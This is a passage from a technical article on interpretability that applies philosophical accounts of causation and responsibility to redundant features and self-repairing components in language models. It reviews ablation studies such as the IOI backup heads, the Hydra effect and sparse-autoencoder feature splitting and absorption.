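Whether a feature counts as a cause also depends on which outcome the researcher picks. In another of Halpern's examples, two people vote for a measure that needs one vote to pass, and a machine adds up the votes. The total corresponds to a pre-activation. Removing either vote alone would have made the total 1 instead of 2, so each vote is by itself a cause of the total being 2. But the measure would still have passed with one vote, so under the 2015 version only the pair is a cause of its passing. Similarly, a feature can be a full cause of a pre-activation's value but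 only part of the cause of that value's effects.

Adding variables can change the answer too. Suppose Halpern's forest-fire model includes separate variables for a fire started by lightning alone, by the match alone, and by both. Only the last is true. If we hold "match alone" at false and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so lightning becomes a full cause even under the 2015 version. Halpern defends this result by arguing that such a model is for people who care how the fire started. In a language model, whether a feature counts as a cause can likewise depend on which intermediate variables a researcher includes in her graph.

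### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, put a number on redundancy, using the 2001 definition. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes was decisive, so $k = 0$ and each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others must change their votes before any one vote is decisive, which gives each voter 1/6.

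With two siblings, either of which can activate $D$ alone, one sibling must go before $D$ depends on the other. So $k = 1$ and each has a responsibility of 1/2, the same value that Chockler and Halpern give Suzy when the two rocks hit together. With $n$ such siblings, $k = n - 1$ and each has a responsibility of $1/n$. If $D$ needs at least $m$ of $n$ equal features, the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{n-m+1}$$

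If $D$ needs 500 of 1,000 features, each feature's degree of responsibility is 1/501. A low degree of responsibility can therefore reflect dilution across many features as well as overdetermination.

A feature's degree of responsibility measures how much protection the other features provide. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance. When three parts of a system each have a responsibility of 1/3, the system can survive the loss of any two. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility. That supports it as an account of human judgement, but a researcher needs other reasons to prefer it for a circuit.

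Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of an effect. They do for siblings that are each sufficient alone, but the six decisive voters in a 6–5 election each have a responsibility of 1, for a total of 6. The measure also depends only on the easiest way to make a feature decisive, which *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises. In the paper's example, the outcome changes if player 3 acts together with either player 1 or player 2. All three players get 1/2, even though player 3 is needed in both cases.

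The paper's alternative is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a player's effect over every order in which the players could join. In the three-player example, player 3 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. In the sigmoid example, a feature accounts for 0.117 when removed first and 0.762 when removed second. Each feature gets the average, 0.439, and together they account for the whole joint effect. This divides the interaction equally between the features, but the equal split comes from the averaging rule, since nothing in the model determines which part of the interaction belongs to which feature.

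All of these numbers also depend on how an auxiliary network splits the activations into features. If one transcoder learns a single feature that drives $D$ and another learns two copies that can each drive it, the degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2, although the language model hasn't changed.

### What would change, and what produced it

Hall argues that people use "cause" for two different relations. One is dependence, which means that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, which means that the cause helps to bring about the effect. A researcher who asks what would change if a feature were deleted is asking about dependence, while one who asks what produced an activation is asking about production.

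Hall holds that whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is happening nearby. This is one of the principles he associates with production, and it explains why a redundant cause can still help to produce its effect. If Suzy's throw would have broken the bottle with Billy absent, and her rock does the same thing when he is present, then her throw helped to produce the break in both cases. Similarly, a feature's contribution to the downstream pre-activation stays the same whether or not a sibling is active, as long as the rescaling factors and attention patterns are held fixed.

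A null ablation is good evidence about deletion. If a researcher removes $a_1$ from the hidden-inhibition example and $C$ stays at 0, then deleting $a_1$ on that input really does leave $C$ unchanged. But compare two possible networks:

$$C = \text{ReLU}(1 - 3a_1 - 3a_2) \qquad C' = \text{ReLU}(1 - 3a_2)$$

With both features active, $C$ and $C'$ are both 0, and they stay at 0 when the researcher removes $a_1$. In the first network $a_1$ pushes the pre-activation down by 3, and in the second it isn't connected. The single ablation gives the same result in both networks, so it can't show whether $a_1$ helps hold the downstream feature at zero.

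An ablation result applies only to the deletion that the researcher tried. In the first network, deleting either inhibitor alone gives a null result, but deleting both could still change the output.

Asking what produced an effect doesn't always identify a single feature either. Hall restricts production to events that happen, so on his view the two inhibitors of $C$ don't produce its failure to activate. The same difficulty affects the OR gate built from ReLU units, whose inputs work by turning off a unit that would otherwise suppress the output. Hall calls this double prevention and treats it as dependence without production. When both inputs are on, the output doesn't depend on either one alone, and neither produces it in his sense. The output does depend on the pair, so the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition still gives a usable answer.

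Philosophers haven't settled on one definition of causation. *Of Humean Bondage* argues against looking for a single causal relation and includes symmetric overdetermination among its examples. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main theories fully analyses causation, though some distinguish useful concepts such as total cause and contributing cause. Halpern says that he knows of no convincing way to prove a definition right, only ways to show that it is useful. A researcher who reports that a feature "is not causal" after a null ablation should therefore say whether she means that deleting it alone changes nothing or that it contributes nothing. Her experiment establishes only the first claim.

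## Backups and counterweights that respond to an ablation

In the sigmoid example, each sibling adds 4 to the downstream pre-activation whether or not the other is present. In trained models, however, the contribution of some components changes when a researcher removes another component. Researchers call this change self-repair if it offsets part of the damage.

The simplest form is a kind of preemption in which Billy throws his rock only if Suzy doesn't throw hers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a formula with this structure. Let $q$ be 1 while a primary component works and 0 after its removal, and let $b$ be the activation of a backup, which is 1 unless a researcher ablates it. The output is

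$$y = q + (1-q)\,b$$

In the intact model, $y$ is 1. Removing only the backup leaves $y$ at 1, and so does removing only the primary, because the second term then rises from 0 to 1. Removing both lowers $y$ to 0.

As with siblings, ablating either component alone has no effect, but ablating both does. Siblings both contribute on every run, so both of their null results are misleading. Here only the primary's null result is misleading, because the backup does contribute nothing on a normal run. The paper uses the formula to prove that a component's activation, gradient and solo ablation effect in the intact model aren't always enough to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component.

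### The IOI circuit

The best-known backups in a language model come from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which GPT-2 small should complete a sentence about John giving Mary a drink with "Mary", not "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

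They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to steer later heads away from "John". Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to.

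To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When they measured each head's direct influence on the output again, heads that previously had little influence now accounted for most of it. They picked the eight most influential heads that didn't already belong to another group and called them backup name movers.

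The eight backup heads are a mixed group, and Wang and colleagues describe their cutoff as arbitrary. Four look much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. Some of the recovery came from the negative name movers, which pushed against the right answer less than before the ablation. One of them, head 10.7, began to push toward it.

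*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the hand-off again. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' direct contribution, which is what their outputs add to the margin without passing through later components, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads lowered the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

The researchers also tested whether the recovery depends on the backups' response. When they removed the name movers and froze the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, presumably because other components react to the freezing. The backups' response also grew as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers, while the response of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

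### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention and MLP layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also deprive later layers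 of information they need.

In their main example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18. The attention heads of layer 20 then contributed more, while other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLP layers had been lowering the top token's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The researchers named the attention response after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

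The responses to an ablation were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation for losing it at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variance. But almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs opposing the logit less, so the fit is weak evidence about backup attention heads.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate counterweights from backups. Let $x$ normally equal an input $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f$. If $f = -x$, later layers cancel whatever $x$ adds, and $y$ is always 0. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, a backup replaces $x$ when it is set to 0, and $y$ stays at $u$. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the change in $y$ can't tell whether later layers were already cancelling $x$ or a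 backup replaced it.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that models develop backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model in this study showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but they call this conjecture. They also leave open whether features, and not just whole layers, show self-repair.

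### Relaxed opposition and rescaling

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains that the negative head 10.7 lowers a token's score when earlier layers already predict that token and it has appeared in the text. In an IOI sentence, the name movers promote "Mary", so 10.7 pushes "Mary" back down. Ablating the name movers leaves 10.7 with less to suppress, which makes up for part of their loss. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 39 percent of self-repair in one narrow task.

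Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair outside such narrow tasks. They ablated single attention heads in several model families on text from The Pile, a large training dataset, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

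Rushing and Nanda mostly studied each attention head on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, ablating a head even raised the correct logit. They concluded that a single clean explanation of self-repair was unlikely.

One of the mechanisms they found requires no other component to change its output. It comes from layer normalisation: removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer, where nothing else can respond,

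$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A divisor only 2 percent smaller offsets more than half of the loss because it enlarges the whole logit, not just the head's share.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91 percent of the selected tokens when the replacement output came from other text, on 99 percent under mean ablation, and on all of them under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, rescaling restored around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent to get a usable average. Rescaling doesn't account for the IOI backups, though. When *Conditional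 Co-Ablation* held the divisors at their normal values, the backups kept about 80 percent of the growth in their ablation effects.

In the other mechanism, MLP neurons partly cancel an earlier head's output. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net contribution is $0.3x$. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, for example, the single most effective of 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most effective on more than 16 percent of the tokens where one head's repair was strongest.

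### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. An ordinary ablation compares only the states before and after, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that responds in proportion to the signal. They therefore varied the signal by degrees.

Their task asks a model whether a factual statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that accounts for 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the right verdict. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

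$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it has the midpoint, which no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one, and at −1 it has the partner's value.

An ordinary ablation also has a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −4 on the true statement, far beyond a full reversal, and a dose of +4 on the false statement, which exaggerates the original signal. Replacing it with 4, the mean of the two, gives a dose of 0 on both. Using the mean over a whole dataset doesn't reliably give a dose of 0. For name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs.

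Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each downstream unit $r$ supports the right verdict at each dose. They gave the unit the value it would have on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how far the margin fell. They fitted the result with a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at dose 0, and the gain $\gamma_r$ is its sensitivity to the core. A unit with a positive gain is a relay. It passes on the core's signal, so its contribution shrinks as the signal weakens. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the signal weakens.

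One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has a constant of about −0.39 and a gain of about −0.40, so it contributes −0.79 in the normal model, −0.39 at dose 0 and roughly nothing at dose −1. It already pushes against the right verdict in the normal model, and it pushes less as the core is weakened. A study that compared only the normal model with dose 0 would record this change as 0.40 of compensation.

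They tested 81 units downstream of the core, mostly single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The gain differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance ($R^2$) in measurements at ½ and −½, depending on the model.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers that could respond, seven fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7's gain of −0.89 was seven times the next largest. Head 11.10 had a curved response until the researchers dosed 10.7 as part of the core. Its response then became straight and its gain nearly quadrupled, because 10.7 had been absorbing the signal that would have moved it.

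### Released opposition or recruited backups

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation weakens opposition that was already present, so no component needs to switch on. This fits head 10.7, the anti-erasure neurons, and the late MLPs in the Chinchilla model well. All of them lower a token's score in the intact model and lower it less once the component promoting that token is removed.

Rushing and Nanda explain the backup name movers differently. They propose that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it produces a signal that suppresses the later heads, which is a form of preemption. If a researcher ablates that first head, a later head does the job instead. As evidence, they report that the backups copy names in some ordinary text, and also on IOI sentences when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But they saw no sign of repair for some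 basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, so the account may cover only some tasks.

A perfectly dormant backup can fit the linear law exactly. In the formula $y = q + (1-q)b$, the backup contributes $1 - q$, which is a line with a constant of 1 and a gain of −1 if $q$ serves as the dose. The dose study is therefore evidence against backups that stay inactive until the signal falls below some threshold, but not against backups that respond gradually.

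A unit's contribution in the normal model is negative if the unit opposes the answer, zero if it is a dormant backup, and positive if it already helps. The eight IOI backups together contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so as a group they were already helping.

The IOI experiment also tested those backups less thoroughly than the count of seven heads out of ten suggests. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the core, so they couldn't respond. Heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of the four that most resemble name movers, could have responded but didn't measurably do so. Name mover 10.0 wasn't part of the core and may have kept working. The core was also still active, since at dose −1 it promotes the other name. If backups respond to a missing name-mover signal, they may not respond when the signal only changes from one name to another.

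The main experiment also covers only one task at a single answer token, and the researchers selected units by their vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't estimate how common counterweights are. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, and other fits predicted them better than the line did. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic gave about a sixth. The responses therefore curve slightly even between −1 and 1. Beyond full reversal, they level off and the line fails. Zero ablation falls in this range for the true statement in the example above.

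The choice of intervention may also explain a disagreement about rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. Swapping one typical activation for another doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing a head does.

### What each pattern predicts

Single, joint and graded ablations give different results for these patterns. In the table, A and B are two components with activations $a$ and $b$, and $a$ is 1 in the intact model. Each number is the drop in output, so a negative number means a rise. The formulas are again made up for illustration.

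| Pattern | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, freeze B | B's contribution as A weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings: $\text{sigmoid}(4a+4b-2)$, $b = 1$ | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.878 | 0.117 | Input to the sigmoid stays at 4 |
| Switching backup: $a + b$, with $b = 1$ only if $a < 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Jumps from 0 to 1 |
| Gradual backup: $a + b$, with $b = 1 - a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises steadily from 0 to 1 |
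| Counterweight: $a + b$, with $b = -0.7a$ | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | Rises steadily from −0.7 to 0 |

Freezing B at its normal value while ablating A distinguishes siblings from backups and counterweights. It makes no difference if B is a sibling, because siblings don't respond to the loss of A. If B is a backup or counterweight, freezing it blocks its response, so the ablation reveals A's full direct contribution.

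Researchers can tell a backup from a counterweight by comparing joint ablation with removing A alone. Also removing the backup raises the loss from 0 to 1, while also removing the counterweight leaves it at 0.3. Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single losses doesn't distinguish them, because the joint loss is larger in both cases (1 against 0 for the backup, and 0.3 against −0.4 for the counterweight). Only graded ablation distinguishes a backup that switches on from one that responds gradually.

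The eight IOI backups fit the backup pattern. Removing the name movers lowers the margin by 0.28, and freezing the backups as well brings the drop to 0.85, so the backups respond. Their direct contribution is positive throughout and nearly triples, whereas that of the counterweight in the table only rises to zero. The backups' response grew with each name mover removed, but that test removed whole heads, so it can't show whether an individual backup responds gradually or switches on at a threshold. Head 10.7, which isn't one of the eight, behaves mostly like a counterweight on the same sentences. Ablating the name movers therefore triggers both responses, and the small drop in the margin doesn't show how much of the recovery came from each.

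## Redundant features found in trained language models

The backups in the IOI circuit are attention heads, which are fixed parts of the model. The number of features and the boundaries between them, however, depend on the SAE or transcoder used to extract them. Two features can be redundant because the model computes the same thing twice, or because the SAE or transcoder has split something the model computes once. Ablating only one of them doesn't distinguish between these cases.

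### Splitting

Larger SAEs tend to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues saw this in three SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest.

Feature splitting creates redundancy only if the narrower features are active on the same input. Suppose a feature for the name "Mary" splits into one that fires when Mary receives something and another that fires when she gives something. Only one of them is active on any given prompt, so ablating that one removes the whole contribution. A researcher who ablates just one of the two and averages over both kinds of prompt will see about half the effect, but she can fix this by analyzing each kind separately. If the SAE instead learns one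 feature for "Mary" and another for women's names, both fire on "Mary" and both may contribute to the same downstream feature. Separating the prompts doesn't help in this case because the two features are active on the same prompt.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how finely an SAE can divide one kind of information. The researchers looked for the features that carry a city's country in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their search learns which SAE features to swap to make the model treat Paris as a Japanese city while leaving the city's other attributes alone. They ran it on three SAEs trained on the same layer, each with about 65,000 features, and it selected 12,900, 3,654 and 2,828 features.

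In the first case, that is a fifth of all the features. But the search covers many cities and may keep more features than necessary. Of the 12,900, about 40 percent had a measurable effect in fewer than eight of the sampled contexts, so many of them probably matter for only a few cities and are rarely active together. The counts are good evidence of splitting but are little help in estimating how many siblings a feature has on one prompt.

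### Absorption

A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, which researchers call feature absorption. This happens because many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the total size of their feature activations.

Suppose a model represents "begins with s" as a direction $g$ and the word "short" as a direction $h$, both of length 1 and at right angles. On the token "short", the activation is $g + h$. An SAE with one feature for each direction sets both to 1, at a total cost of 2. But it could instead give its "short" feature the combined direction

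$$\frac{g+h}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and set that feature alone to $\sqrt{2}$. The result is the same vector at a cost of 1.41. Training therefore rewards the SAE for leaving the "begins with s" feature at zero on "short", even though it fires on most other words that begin with s.

Ablating the general feature on "short" has no effect, because its activation is already zero. The $g$ direction is still in the stream, where a later feature can read it, so the null result doesn't show that the model makes no use of the word's first letter.

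Absorption can also be partial. If the general feature supplies 0.3 of $g$ on this token and the "short" feature supplies the other 0.7, both affect whatever reads $g$. They then fully qualify as siblings, even though the model wrote $g$ only once. A researcher who looks for siblings by label is unlikely to pair them, because the label "short" doesn't suggest that the feature also carries spelling information.

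One response is to change the SAE. A Matryoshka SAE, one of the three types that Hoang and colleagues tested, is trained to reconstruct the activation from its first few features alone, then from a larger group, and so on. Training therefore penalizes a general feature in the first group for failing to activate when a specific feature in a later group covers the same case. This reduces absorption, but researchers still have to choose which features to ablate together.

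### Copies in other layers and at other tokens

Features with much the same meaning often appear in several layers. What this implies for an ablation depends on what the auxiliary networks describe.

An SAE on the residual stream describes everything the stream holds at that point. If an early layer writes "China" into the stream, the SAEs for the next ten layers may each have a China feature, because the stream carries the vector forward. These features are upstream and downstream of one another, not siblings. Removing the first one also removes the vector from the later layers, unless a later component writes it again.

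Transcoder features describe what each MLP adds to the residual stream. If the MLPs in layers 5 and 9 both write "China" into the stream, a feature in layer 12 receives the sum of the two contributions, and the two transcoder features are siblings. Removing the layer-5 feature leaves the layer-9 contribution in place, as long as the layer-9 MLP doesn't depend on the layer-5 MLP.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B across layers. For each prompt, they took the five most active features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9, and dropped features that fire on more than 1 percent of ordinary text. Each connected group that remained became a candidate component.

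On a prompt that asks for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. When Deng and colleagues set all the features in the China component to zero, "Madrid" rose to 39 percent, followed by "Warsaw", "Rome", "Paris" and "Berlin", all capitals of other countries. "Beijing" dropped out of the top five, so its probability was at most about 5 percent. Ablating the "capital city" component instead lowered "Beijing" to 6.4 percent and raised "China" to 6.7 percent.

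This shows that the component carries information about the country, but not that its features are redundant. Deng and colleagues removed the features in every layer at once, and removing the earliest one might have had most of the effect. The grouping rule can also group unrelated features. If two features are active only on the same single token of the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. Some of the features' automatic descriptions suggest that this happened. Components for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland, and none of the components from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

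Deng and colleagues report that these components capture concepts more fully than individual features do. That would be true if the features were redundant and masked one another's effects, but also if each contributed a separate share of the concept. In their translation and verb tasks, no single component gave a clean result, so they represented each word by the union of several components. Each of these had a visible effect when ablated alone, which points more to divided content than to masked effects.

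Copies at other tokens are easier to overlook. Attention heads can fetch information from any earlier token, so an edit at the last token removes only what has reached that token by the edited layer. In the IOI task, a researcher might remove "Mary" from the last token after layer 9, but the original "Mary" token still holds the name. Any name-copying head in layer 10 or 11 can then copy the name to the last token again. This can happen even when no feature in the edited layer is a sibling.

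### The error term as an unlabelled sibling

The error term can push a downstream feature in the same direction as a named feature. The error term isn't on any list of candidates, so a search for sibling features will never find it.

The usual training penalty makes such overlap likely. Suppose an activation contains an amount $a$ of a feature's direction, and the SAE chooses a feature activation $f$ to minimise

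$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The first term is the squared error and the second is the penalty, with strength $\lambda$. The minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the feature's activation is 4.5, and the missing 0.5 ends up in the error term. A researcher who sets the feature to zero therefore leaves a tenth of the original activation along that direction in place. A real SAE has many overlapping features and doesn't always reach this minimum, but the penalty still pulls activations down in the same way. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage because they have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

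How much the error term hides depends on what the researcher does with it. Let it take the place of the second sibling in the earlier example:

$$B = \text{sigmoid}(4a + 4\varepsilon - 2)$$

With $a$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 1, there are several ways to measure the effect of removing $a$.

| Treatment of the error term | Before | After | Apparent effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in both runs | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.117 |
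| Left out of both runs | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.762 |
| Kept in the first run, left out of the second | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.878 |

Published experiments differ on this choice. When Hoang and colleagues removed groups of features, they added the original error back, as in the first row. When they measured single features, they compared two runs that both used only the SAE's reconstruction, as in the second row. They explain that comparing the ablated reconstruction with the original activation would mix the feature's effect with the loss of the error term. Deng and colleagues also replaced the stream with the SAE's output when they edited features. If they compared the results with the unedited model, the missing error caused some of the change, although it alone is unlikely to have changed the output from Beijing to a list of other capitals.

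Leaving the error terms out of both runs removes the unlabelled sibling, but it also changes the model under study, as the damage to Pythia-70M's grammar showed. An effect measured this way may therefore not hold in the intact model.

### Name features in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* trained an SAE on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activations at the last token of IOI prompts. Each of the 16 names in the prompts had at least one feature that fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly or not at all when it was the repeated name. The ten most selective features each corresponded to a different name.

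Removing a feature lowered the model's margin by 0.67 logits on average on prompts where the answer was the feature's own name, and barely changed the margin on other prompts. The average margin was about 3.7 logits, so one feature accounted for less than a fifth of it. These features therefore affect the model's output, and the effect is easy to detect by ablating a single feature.

Removing fifteen features together left 98 percent of answers correct, but the change in the margin is more informative. If removing one feature lowers the margin by 0.67 logits on one prompt in sixteen, then removing $k$ features for $k$ different names should lower the average margin by $0.67k/16$ logits, provided the names are equally common and the effects are additive.

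| Features removed | Average margin | Measured loss | Loss expected if effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | – | – |
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3.54 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3.47 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The measured losses are close to the prediction for up to ten features. The last five added no further loss, perhaps because they are weaker or because some of them belong to names that the first ten already cover. A later test in the same paper found an average effect of 0.89 logits instead of 0.67, which would raise every figure in the last column. With either average, there is no sign of the excess loss that appears when features mask one another's effects.

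Accuracy fell to 98.4 percent after the first ablation and stayed there through the fifteenth. (One wrong answer in a batch of 64 would produce this number.)

The feature set here is incomplete. On any one prompt, the researcher removed the right name's own feature but little else that supports that name. About 3 logits of the margin come from other sources, which the experiment doesn't identify.

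The paper's SAE had about 87 active features on a typical prompt, and the fifteen name features together explained only 31 percent of the variance in the activations. The rest is unlikely to be in the error term, since the full SAE explained 99.7 percent, although a small error can still matter if it points in the right direction. The tests on new names are more suggestive. The strongest feature was number 103 for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, 179 for Lucy and Emma, and 181 for Peter and Paul. None of these was among the ten most selective features for the original names. If they also fire on "Mary", they could be more general counterparts of the Mary feature, and removing them together with it would be a much better test than removing fourteen features for other names. The paper doesn't report that test.

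Another result suggests that a feature's importance depends on what else is available. The experimenter reworded the prompts from "When … went to" to "After … arrived at" and made other small changes. The ten features still fired almost as strongly, and the model's margin was 3.22. But the average effect of removing a feature on its own prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and the effect for the Sid feature fell from 0.85 to 0.08. With the new wording, other contributions may have mattered more, or later layers may have used these features less. A researcher who had tested only the reworded prompts might have concluded that the Sid feature did nothing.

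Ranking features by selectivity may also be a poor way to find the important ones. Sid's feature was the most selective of the ten but had one of the smallest effects, while Jane's was moderately selective and had the largest. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With only ten features, that could be chance, but it gives no reason to expect the most selective feature to have the largest effect.

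### Nine features in an in-context task

The opposite pattern appears in an experiment by Hoang and colleagues on tasks that a model has to work out from its prompt. In one task, Word Content, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of words. For example, it might show that lists containing "produce" and "smell" get the label "find". The model then has to label a new list. It can't rely on what it knows about the words, because their meanings are unrelated to the labels.

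One study generated 50,000 examples from 1,000 families of prompts, each with its own words and labels, and kept only the examples that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly. It selected SAE features that were active at the last token on at least 90 percent of all examples, and on at least 90 percent of the examples in at least 90 percent of the families. The second requirement excludes features tied to particular words or labels. Nine features in the TopK SAE met both requirements.

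Removing all nine at the last token cut accuracy from 100 percent to 18.4 percent. As a control, Hoang and colleagues removed nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength. Across 20 such sets, accuracy averaged 93.6 percent. They ran the same comparison on two more types of SAE and three more tasks: copying a sequence of random words, applying a rule about invented categories (PrOntoQA), and translating a word after a few examples. The table lists, in order, the number of removed features, the accuracy after removing them, and the average accuracy for the matched random sets.

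| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word Content | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| PrOntoQA | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

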